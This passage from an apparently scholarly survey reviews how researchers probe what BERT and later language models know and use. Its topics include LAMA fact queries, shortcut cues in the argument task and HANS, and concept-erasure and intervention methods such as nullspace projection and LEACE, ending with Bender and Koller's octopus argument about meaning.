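*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, the set of queries that Kassner and Schütze later altered with negation and misleading hints. A knowledge base stores facts as triples, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). For each relation, Petroni and colleagues wrote a template, filled in the subject and masked the object to produce queries like "Dante was born in ___". BERT, without fine-tuning, ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. Every correct answer must be a single token. The score is the percentage of queries where the right answer ranks first, averaged over relations.

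The facts come from four sources. Google-RE covers people's birth dates, birthplaces and places of death. T-REx covers 41 relations from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. ConceptNet contains everyday knowledge, such as that ravens can fly. The fourth source is a set of rewritten questions from SQuAD.

| Source | Facts | Always the most common answer | System that reads the text | BERT-base | BERT-large |
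|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | | 37.5 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

On Google-RE and T-REx, BERT was compared with a relation extractor, a program trained to find such triples in text. Petroni and colleagues gave the extractor Wikipedia sentences that state the facts, and they counted its answer even if it had attached the right object to the wrong subject. Without that lenient scoring, it scored only 1.2 on Google-RE and 6.1 on T-REx. BERT had to answer from its parameters alone, so matching the extractor was impressive, and the researchers suggested that language models might one day replace knowledge bases extracted from text.

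Still, BERT-large got about two thirds of the T-REx queries wrong. It scored 74.5 on the two relations that pair each subject with a single object, such as capitals, but 24.3 on relations where both sides can have several partners. Its wrong answers were usually of the right type. When asked for the singer Joe Cocker's record label, it ranked EMI above the correct answer, Capitol. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned only which words occur together. It was more accurate when the answer was common in its training text, but the subject's frequency did not have the same effect.

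### Guessing from names and prompts

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) found that BERT-base gave "Italian" as the native language of Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. BERT-base predicted "Albanian" for Orane Demazis and "English" for Annick Alane, who were also French-speaking actors.

To measure the effect, they removed queries in which a name could give away the answer. They first removed those in which the subject contains the answer, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___", which made up 12 per cent of the total. Then they gave BERT prompts such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___" and deleted the original query if its answer was among the top three predictions for any part of the person's name. BERT-large's score on Google-RE and T-REx fell from 30.6 to 24.6 after the first step and to 23.0 after both.

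Helpful names probably explain most of the original drop in BERT's score, rather than the remaining queries being harder. When Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a vector for the person or thing itself, learned from Wikipedia, deleting the same queries lowered the score by less than one point. The names inflated BERT's original score, but BERT kept about three quarters of it after the deletions.

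Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, suspected that BERT could often guess from the prompt without using the subject. In LAMA, a few answers are right for a large share of the queries. Cao, Lin and colleagues built a comparable dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as T-REx, but made every answer to a relation equally common.

| BERT-large, averages over relations (%) | LAMA (T-REx) | WIKI-UNI |
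|---|---|---|
| Queries covered by the five most common right answers | 48.0 | 7.8 |
| Queries covered by BERT's five most common predictions | 57.9 | 52.2 |
| Accuracy of always giving the most common answer | 22.0 | 1.7 |
| BERT's accuracy | 30.4 | 16.5 |

BERT kept predicting the same few answers even when they were rarely right. Cao and colleagues then masked the subject as well, as in "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions for the last blank correlated above 0.6 with those it made when the prompt included the subject. They concluded that LAMA scores mainly measure how well the answers BERT most often gives to a prompt match those in the data set.

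Their figures don't fully support this. A system that ignored the subject could score only about 2 per cent on WIKI-UNI, and BERT scored 16.5. BERT's lead over always giving the most common answer was larger on WIKI-UNI (15 points) than on LAMA (8 points). BERT must have made considerable use of the subject, although it may again have been partly guessing from names.

### Better prompts

A model can also answer wrongly because of how the query is worded. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with "Intel", but correctly completed "___ released the DirectX" with "Microsoft". Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, therefore treated the result from any single prompt as only a lower bound on what a model knows. They collected new prompts from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and made others by translating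 prompts into German and back. They used a separate set of facts to select and weight the prompts.

Using the best single prompt for each relation raised BERT-large's accuracy on T-REx from 32.3 to 39.4 per cent, and using a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 43.9 per cent. For people's religions, replacing "is affiliated with the ___ religion" with "who converted to ___" raised accuracy by 60 percentage points.

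Cao and colleagues objected that such prompts succeed because the answers they tend to produce fit the data better. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, "used to work in ___" scored 11.0, while "was born in ___" scored 40.3 even though it is about birthplace. Jiang and colleagues had partly guarded against this by also averaging accuracy across distinct answers, so that a common answer such as "French" counts no more than a rare one. Always giving the most common answer scores only 2.2 on this measure, and BERT-large improved from 25.7 to 30.7. Much of the larger gain on the ordinary measure probably came from favouring common answers, but better wording also seems to have recovered some facts.

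A LAMA score is thus a poor measure of how much a model knows. In *CoLAKE* (2020), RoBERTa-base scored 24.7 on T-REx and BERT-base scored 32.5, although RoBERTa-base was trained on much more text and usually outperforms BERT-base. Wording also affects newer models on multiple-choice tests. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) paraphrased only the wrong options in a set of school science questions, which reduced accuracy by about 12 to 13 per cent in models with one to eight billion parameters. It found that frontier models were also sensitive to phrasing.

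### Choosing a missing premise

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a model a claim, a reason for it and two possible unstated premises, called warrants. The model has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

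BERT-large reached 77 per cent in the best of 20 runs, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious, because the items seem to require knowledge about the world that nobody had supplied. They looked for words that give the answer away, and measured each such cue in two ways:

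coverage = items in which only one warrant contains the cue / all items

productivity = items in which the warrant with the cue is right / items in which only one warrant contains the cue

The strongest cue was "not", with a coverage of 64 per cent and a productivity of 61 per cent, so picking the warrant with "not" is right somewhat more often than chance when the rule applies. Its productivity was only 52 per cent in the test items, so BERT must have used other cues as well. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, its best run still reached 71 per cent accuracy.

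They then added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the answers swapped. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so a model can't tell from the warrant's wording alone whether it is right. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50 per cent on the balanced test and never exceeded 53.

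Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair description of these fine-tuned models, but they were trained on only 1,210 items, in which cues such as "not" were a fairly reliable guide to the correct answer. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, had reported that simpler networks failed after training on items with negated claims added, and took this as a sign that the task could not be solved from the words alone. On the original items, models could evidently score quite well that way.

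### Sentences that share their words

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, a dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). The model scored 84 per cent on MNLI's own test. They suspected that it was using shortcuts based on shared words, so they built a test set named HANS, with 30,000 pairs made from 30 sentence templates. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half, which includes these examples.

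| Shortcut: the hypothesis follows if | Premise | Does not follow | BERT's accuracy when the shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| all its words are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16 |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4 |
| it is a complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16 |

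On HANS, where guessing would score 50 per cent, BERT scored at least 95 per cent when the shortcuts gave the right answer. It never recognised that a sentence like "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Three linguists averaged 97 per cent. Crowd workers averaged only 76 per cent, but they were about equally accurate whether or not the shortcuts worked, so they don't seem to have used them.

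### One hundred fine-tuning runs

Results from a single fine-tuned model can be misleading. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, their scores ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. On pairs that swap subject and object, scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with an average of 19, so the zero in the original study was partly due to chance.

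Their explanation is that many different settings of the parameters fit the training data equally well, and small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. Later work, recounted in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this explanation. The runs that handled overlap well and those that relied on it ended up in separate "basins", regions of low training loss with higher loss between them.

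Scores on ordinary tests also vary between runs, partly because the tests are small. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. On an unlimited test set, it would be an estimated 0.21 and 2.08. BERT-base's runs were therefore nearly equally good at the task while BERT-large's truly differed, though both spreads were far smaller than the one on HANS.

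### Pretraining or fine-tuning data?

The HANS failures are due in large part to MNLI's training data. In 2,419 of its training pairs, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Of these, 2,158 support the overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could classify them correctly with a second shortcut based on negation. Other datasets have similar flaws. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) trained a small network on only the hypotheses from SNLI, a forerunner of MNLI. The network chose the correct label out of three 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 89.4 per cent when given both sentences.

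The pretrained network probably had the grammatical information it needed, since Goldberg had found that BERT matches verbs to their subjects well. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100 per cent. BERT might have just memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some sentence types left out of the training data. BERT's accuracy at rejecting one omitted type of inference, such as from "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" to "The lawyer saw the banker", rose from 22 to 98 per cent. But its accuracy on valid inferences from passives, such as from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors", fell from 100 per cent to zero. The training data still contained passive premises with invalid conclusions, and BERT had apparently learned to reject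 every conclusion drawn from a passive premise.

Fine-tuning can also bring out the information without HANS-like examples. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts in the training data and trains BERT-base to rely on them less. Accuracy on examples where word overlap misleads rose from 9.5 to 54.3 per cent, though results varied widely between runs. Accuracy on MNLI fell by only about one point.

These results make HANS and the argument task weak evidence about the limits of pretraining. Still, pretraining did not make BERT reliably use what it knew about subjects and objects. A person who read MNLI's examples would be unlikely to conclude that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", no matter how often word overlap predicted the label. Bender and Koller could therefore cite such failures to argue against claims that BERT understands language. The LAMA results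 are more direct evidence about pretraining, because BERT answered those queries without fine-tuning.

### Newer models and newer shortcuts

Larger models do much better on HANS. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) compared a fine-tuned BERT-base with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received only instructions. The paper also tested adding a graph of each sentence's meaning, showing who did what to whom.

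| | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33 | 50 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned, average of 10 runs | 84 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 82 |
| GPT-4o with meaning graphs | 75 | 87 |

BERT judged that the hypothesis followed in 94.7 per cent of the HANS pairs. GPT-4o clearly did not have this bias, and its score of 82 per cent is higher than the crowd workers' average but lower than the linguists'. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The last row also shows that a model can improve its HANS score without getting better at inference. The graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences and made GPT-4o less likely to accept hypotheses in general, which raised its score on HANS and lowered it on MNLI.

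Large models still use shortcuts. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that they drew inferences from metaphors more accurately when the premise and hypothesis shared more wording, which may explain much of their apparent success. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that several language models relied on a subtler cue, an accidental link in the training data between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area. The study did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Guesses based on such correlations may also be hard to catch, since *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that these correlations undermine methods for detecting a model's false statements.

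People who build new inference tests now often check them for these cues. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), which introduces a Hebrew test, trains classifiers on the hypotheses alone. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of knowledge about Southeast Asian cultures, tries a rule that picks one of three labels based only on how many words the sentences share. Filtering the data lowered the rule's F1 score from 57 to 40 on the hard version of the test, but only to 54 on the normal version.

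## Interventions: does the model use what a probe can find?

Ravichander and colleagues could read tense from networks that did not need it for their task. Likewise, a probe may find grammatical number in BERT's vector for "dog" even if BERT does not use it to choose between "bites" and "bite". To test whether BERT uses it, researchers edit the vector, run the rest of the network as usual, and check whether the prediction changes.

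### Projecting out a direction

To delete a property from a vector, one first has to know where it is. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a method called iterative nullspace projection, which uses probes to search for it. A linear probe with weights *w* responds only to the part of a vector *x* that lies along *w*. Subtracting that part makes the probe useless:

x′ = x − ( (w · x) / (w · w) ) w

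Suppose four words have vectors of two numbers, and the property is singular or plural.

| Word | Original vector | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| cat | (4, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| dogs | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| cats | (2, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |

The first probe might classify a word as singular if the word's first entry is above 2.5, which is correct for every word here. The probe's weights are (1, 0), so the projection sets the first entry to zero. A new probe can still separate the words by their second entry, so a second projection removes that entry too. The procedure stops when no linear probe can do better than always guessing the most common label. In this example, the projections have also removed the difference between dogs and cats.

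Much more of a real vector survives, because it has hundreds of dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues tried the method on GloVe vectors for words associated with men or women. A linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3 per cent after 35 rounds. A small neural network was still 85.0 per cent accurate. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT's later layers, which are not linear, might still use what remains.

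### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this procedure to BERT-base. They deleted a property from the last layer's vectors, passed the result to BERT's output layer, and counted how often the model still predicted the right word. Deleting directions could make predictions worse regardless of what those directions encode, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

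In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any deletion was 94 per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Dimensions deleted (of 768) | Word accuracy, random deletion | Word accuracy, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
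| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.085) between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion, and concluded that a good probe score does not mean the model uses the information. Six properties are too few to show that there is no correlation. The probe scores are also hard to compare, because always guessing the most common label is right 11 per cent of the time for dependency labels and 86 per cent for named entities. Phrase boundaries are better evidence for the conclusion, because probes found them far more often than guessing would, yet deleting them did no harm. BERT may use them only in earlier layers, since deleting them from the middle layers did lower accuracy somewhat when the word was masked.

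Elazar and colleagues also concluded, on thin evidence, that dependency labels are important for predicting words. Their procedure left only 30 dimensions, and random deletion did nearly as much damage. The result for the 12 parts of speech is more convincing, and it held when BERT had to predict masked words, as it does in training. Removing part-of-speech information then reduced accuracy from 57.0 to 33.3 per cent, whereas random deletion reduced it only to 54.6. The loss was greatest for grammatical words, and in some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Accuracy dropped from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent on conjunctions and from 82.3 to 16.6 on determiners, but only from 42.9 to 34.3 on nouns. This difference makes sense, because knowing that a missing word is a conjunction leaves few candidates, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

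As a further check, they gave the output layer the correct labels and retrained it. Restoring the 12 parts of speech raised accuracy on masked words to 66.5 per cent, above its original level. With dependency labels, accuracy recovered to only 20.5 per cent, so deleting them must have destroyed a lot of other information too.

### Erasing less

A gentler method is to project out the direction along which the class averages differ. In the four-word example, the average singular vector is (3.5, 1.5) and the average plural vector is (1.5, 3.5), so that direction is (1, −1). Projecting it out turns both "dog" and "dogs" into (2, 2) and both "cat" and "cats" into (3, 3), which removes number in a single step but keeps the difference between the animals. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this idea on gender in word vectors. One projection hid gender from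 linear classifiers about as well as the iterative method had, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

*LEACE* (2023) proved why it works. A linear classifier's average score for a class is simply its score for the class's average vector. If all the averages are the same, the classifier has nothing to go on, and under any convex loss (a broad family that includes the usual training losses) it can do no better than give one constant answer. The converse also holds, so equal averages are exactly the condition for erasing a property from the view of linear classifiers. Many edits satisfy it, and LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least:

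r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. *W* rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the directions in which they vary with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

*LEACE* repeated amnesic probing on BERT-base with 18 part-of-speech tags. Its method deleted 17 dimensions, while nullspace projection deleted 360 and still left some of the information behind. The choice of method also changed the conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech. Nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 for visible words, after subtracting the effect of random deletion. The pipeline studies, by contrast, had placed parts of speech near the bottom of the network, where probes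 detect them most easily.

Because LEACE does so little damage, it can erase a property from every layer of a model at once. In the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An earlier method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

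Even the gentler edit may exaggerate how much the model relies on parts of speech. In Pythia-6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57, although a model that ignored context and guessed words by their frequency would score 2.66. Losing information about parts of speech shouldn't make a model worse than that. Part of the increase probably occurred because the edited vectors were unlike any the later layers had processed in training, so those layers handled them badly.

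A property erased across a whole data set may still be detectable within a group. Ravfogel and colleagues gave the example of biographies from which a method has erased gender across all professions, but in which a classifier might still detect it among the nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same distinction. It notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a property with two values, which leaves many others where the property could survive within groups.

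### Reversing a property

The drawback of deletion is that almost any damage would be expected to worsen predictions. A more specific test is to change the property's value and see whether the prediction changes to match. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues did this in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), using sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". If BERT uses the clause boundary, editing the masked word's vector to mark it as inside the clause should make "are", which agrees with "officers", more likely.

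They used nullspace projection to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. To keep grammatical number out of those directions, they used only past-tense training sentences, since most English verbs don't show number in the past tense. They then flipped the vector to the other side along each direction and quadrupled its component in that direction.

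In BERT-base, the edit raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, from about 8 per cent. The opposite edit, which marks the word more firmly as outside the clause, lowered this probability by at most 2 points, but it was already low. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, the opposite edit lowered it by up to 16 points. Neither edit had a significant effect when the two nouns agreed in number, and edits along random directions did not produce this pattern. Directions from one type of relative clause also worked on others, though less strongly. Probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers.

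Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, got a much larger effect by editing number itself. If b₁ to b₈ are the directions that encode number and λⱼ is the vector's coordinate along bⱼ, the edited vector is

h̃ = h − α Σⱼ λⱼ bⱼ

The edit deletes number when α = 1, turning a coordinate of 2 into 0, and reverses it when α = 2, turning 2 into −2. Before the edit, BERT-base chose correctly between "is" and "are" in 91.7 per cent of sentences. When Hao and Linzen edited every word's vector at layer 8, it chose *incorrectly* in 84.6 per cent. Damage alone would tend to push the score towards 50 per cent, so this reversal is strong evidence that BERT uses these directions to determine number. Hao and Linzen found similar results in 25 other BERT models trained from different starting weights.

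The edit also seems to have been specific to number. Applying it to words other than nouns and verbs didn't make BERT any worse at predicting them, whereas an edit along eight random directions multiplied BERT's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on those words by about 53.

These headline figures come from α = 5, which turns a coordinate of 2 into −8, four times as far from zero. BERT may never produce such a value by itself. The experiment therefore shows that a large enough change along these directions can control the verb, which is slightly weaker than the title's claim that the directions determine it. Hao and Linzen acknowledge that the meaning of nearby words might also matter in ordinary text.

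### How number gets from the subject to the verb

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) traced grammatical number through BERT-base by erasing it from either the subject or the masked verb at a single layer. They then measured how many percentage points accuracy fell on Wikipedia sentences.

| Layer edited | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
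|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number erased at the subject | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number erased at the masked verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect above layer 0. In the lower layers BERT depends on the subject's vector, and in the top layers on the verb's. At layer 8 it hardly depends on either, so the information must be available from other words. This fits Hao and Linzen's finding that at layer 8 they could reverse the verb's number only by editing every position. Editing the subject alone left BERT correct in 57.5 per cent of cases.

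By blocking attention, Lasri and colleagues confirmed that much of the information about the subject reaches the masked verb through intermediate words. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when they prevented the verb from attending to the subject, even over many layers. It fell by up to about 40 points when they prevented every word from attending to the subject.

They also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Erasing the directions for verb number from a noun didn't hurt the model's performance, and neither did erasing the directions for noun number from a verb. But a single linear probe trained on both could detect number almost perfectly in each, which would have suggested a shared encoding that the network doesn't use.

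### From probes to mechanisms

Interventions are still a minority method in research on syntax, used in 19 per cent of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed. They are central, though, to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the procedures a network has learned. Researchers in that field usually take the replacement value from another sentence instead of calculating a mirror image, so the value is at least one the model actually produces.

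Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, used such swaps to compare ways of finding a property's direction, on 29 grammatical tasks in English. The model processes "The author near the senators" (*b*) and "The authors near the senators" (*s*). If f(b) and f(s) are the vectors at some point in the network and *a* is a direction of length 1, the edited vector is

f* = f(b) + [ (f(s) − f(b)) · a ] a

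The first sentence's vector changes only in its position along *a*, which is taken from the second sentence's vector. If *a* encodes number in a form the model uses, "are" should become more likely.

In the largest Pythia model that Arora and colleagues tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, a linear probe's direction scored 3.42 on a logarithmic scale of effect, where 0 means no effect. A random direction scored 0.01. Distributed alignment search, which trains the direction to change the model's output, scored 9.95, but it is powerful enough to make a model produce arbitrary answers. Arora and colleagues corrected for this using Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, after which the probe scored 3.79 and distributed alignment search scored 2.48. The probe also scored higher in every other model with at least 160 million parameters. On these tasks, probes do find directions that the models use,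 though a good probe score doesn't guarantee this.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, looked for the components that carry out subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B, a left-to-right model from Google. They ran the model on sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, copied the output of one component at a time from one run into the other, and measured how the model's prediction of the verb changed. One attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect. Its output shifts along a single direction, one way for singular subjects and the other way for plural ones. In the feed-forward part of the same layer, one unit responds to this signal. It promotes "are" and "were" when its value is positive, and "is" and "has" when its value is negative.

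The head spreads its attention broadly over the sentence, so a search like the early ones in BERT, which looked for heads that link verbs to subjects, would have missed it. By the time the head operates, the words after the subject already contain information about number, much as in BERT.

The same head was the most important in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the number direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output in Spanish ones, which turned singular verb predictions into plural ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. They found a similar head in two other Gemma models, though in Gemma 2 2B the English direction completely reversed only the plural Spanish verbs. As they point out, the evidence comes from one family of models and two fairly similar languages.

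*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families, and found that the sharing is only partial. The models use more similar sets of heads for languages whose verbs visibly agree with their subjects than for pairs that include a language without such agreement. English resembles the first group mainly in the third person singular, where its verbs change form. The models seem to reuse components when two languages require the same operation. The study covers attention heads but not the feed-forward units that process their output.

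The components that researchers identify also depend partly on the sentences they choose. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits for subject–verb agreement from five models. A circuit is a set of connections that can do a task when isolated from the rest of the network, and these circuits kept, on average, about 90 per cent or more of each model's accuracy. Circuits based on common nouns had different connections from those based on rare nouns, but circuits based on different samples of equally common nouns also differed from each other. A published diagram of "the" agreement circuit may therefore show only one of several that work equally well.

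Since it is this hard to work out how a model handles one rule of grammar, a complete account of a large model is a long way off. Two of the best-known interpretability teams have stopped making such an account their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, announced a move in December 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring their internal activity directly is more urgent.

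## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Bender and Koller claimed that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way ...", however much text it processes. The claim covers any system trained only to predict text, whether from left to right, like the GPT models, or by filling in hidden words, like BERT. They cited BERT's failures on HANS and the argument task as a warning, but their main argument does not depend on any test result.

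The paper grew out of arguments on Twitter. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that people kept insisting to her that language models understand. One argument was over a proposal to use BERT to fill in the blacked-out passages of the Mueller report. Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, suggested that an academic version of the argument would end the dispute, but Bender said it did not.

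### Form, conventional meaning and intent

Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning, as Bender and Koller define it, connects form to something outside language. People speak for a purpose, for instance to inform, to request or just to be sociable, and this purpose is the communicative intent. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of intents, meaning is a relation

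M ⊆ E × I

In this argument, meaning is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which the expression *e* can evoke the intent *i*, and understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*.

An expression's conventional meaning stays constant across all its uses. Suppose a sign on a gate reads "the dog bites". The conventional meaning is that a certain dog bites, and the owner's intent is to keep strangers out. A vet who reads the same words in a patient's file will take them as advice to wear gloves. A language such as English therefore has a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, that pairs expressions with conventional meanings. The listener first works out the conventional meaning, then infers the intent from the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind.

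Bender and Koller required only that conventional meaning have some interpretation, and did not choose between theories of it. The interpretation could be, for example, a way to test a sentence for truth against a model of the world, so *C* also connects language to something outside it. Intents can concern bank accounts or imaginary worlds, so the argument is not only about things people can see or hear.

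Under these definitions, *M* and *C* connect forms to things that are not forms, but a language model's training data contain only forms. The argument is that data from one side of a relation do not provide enough information to learn the relation, so the model cannot learn *M* or *C*.

### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never observed the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

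At first this may well work, because A and B mostly exchange small talk, where a reply only has to be friendly and coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one, and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, but it has seen them in contexts similar to those of "mango" and "nail". B often answered messages about such things with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A may accept the reply, but only because she makes sense of it herself. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus cannot help, and Bender and Koller say it would fail the test if A survived long enough to notice.

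Bender and Koller named two precedents for their story. In John Searle's Chinese room (1980), a person who knows no Chinese answers written Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books, and to people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese. Searle assumed the answers were perfect and denied that they amount to understanding. Bender and Koller ask instead whether a system could ever learn such rules from form alone. Stevan Harnad (1990) pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary written for Chinese speakers, because every definition leads only to more unknown words. He called the task of connecting symbols to things the symbol grounding problem.

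### Programs, photographs and children

Two simpler cases involve no conversation. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but has no access to a compiler or to any program's inputs and outputs. It must then run a program. This case avoids the complication of speakers' intentions, because the meaning of a program is the function from its inputs to its outputs. In the other case, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It must then answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and unfair, and say this is the point, because the training data lacks what would make them fair.

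They also replied to the claim that children learn a language just by listening. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from a voice behind a screen.

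This answers the claim about children well but only weakly supports the claim about machines. Television has pictures, so if children learn nothing from it, they lack interaction rather than a view of the world. The Mandarin study was about speech sounds, which belong to form. Language models learn form extremely well from passive exposure, so they evidently differ from infants in this respect.

### Can text reveal what lies behind it?

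The paper claims that text cannot teach the meaning relation, and that a learner with only text would therefore fail a sensitive enough test in conversation. Someone who agrees with Searle could accept the first claim but reject the second, and expect the octopus to fool A forever.

The claim about learning is weakest where it moves from "meaning is not in the data" to "meaning cannot be learned from the data". Statistical methods often recover things that are not in the data. A hidden Markov model, for example, can infer a sequence of unobserved states from the observations they produce. BERT's training text contained no dependency trees, but researchers could recover much of their structure from its vectors. Bender and Koller describe text as a projection of people's intents through the meaning relation, and a projection can preserve a lot of information about what it projects.

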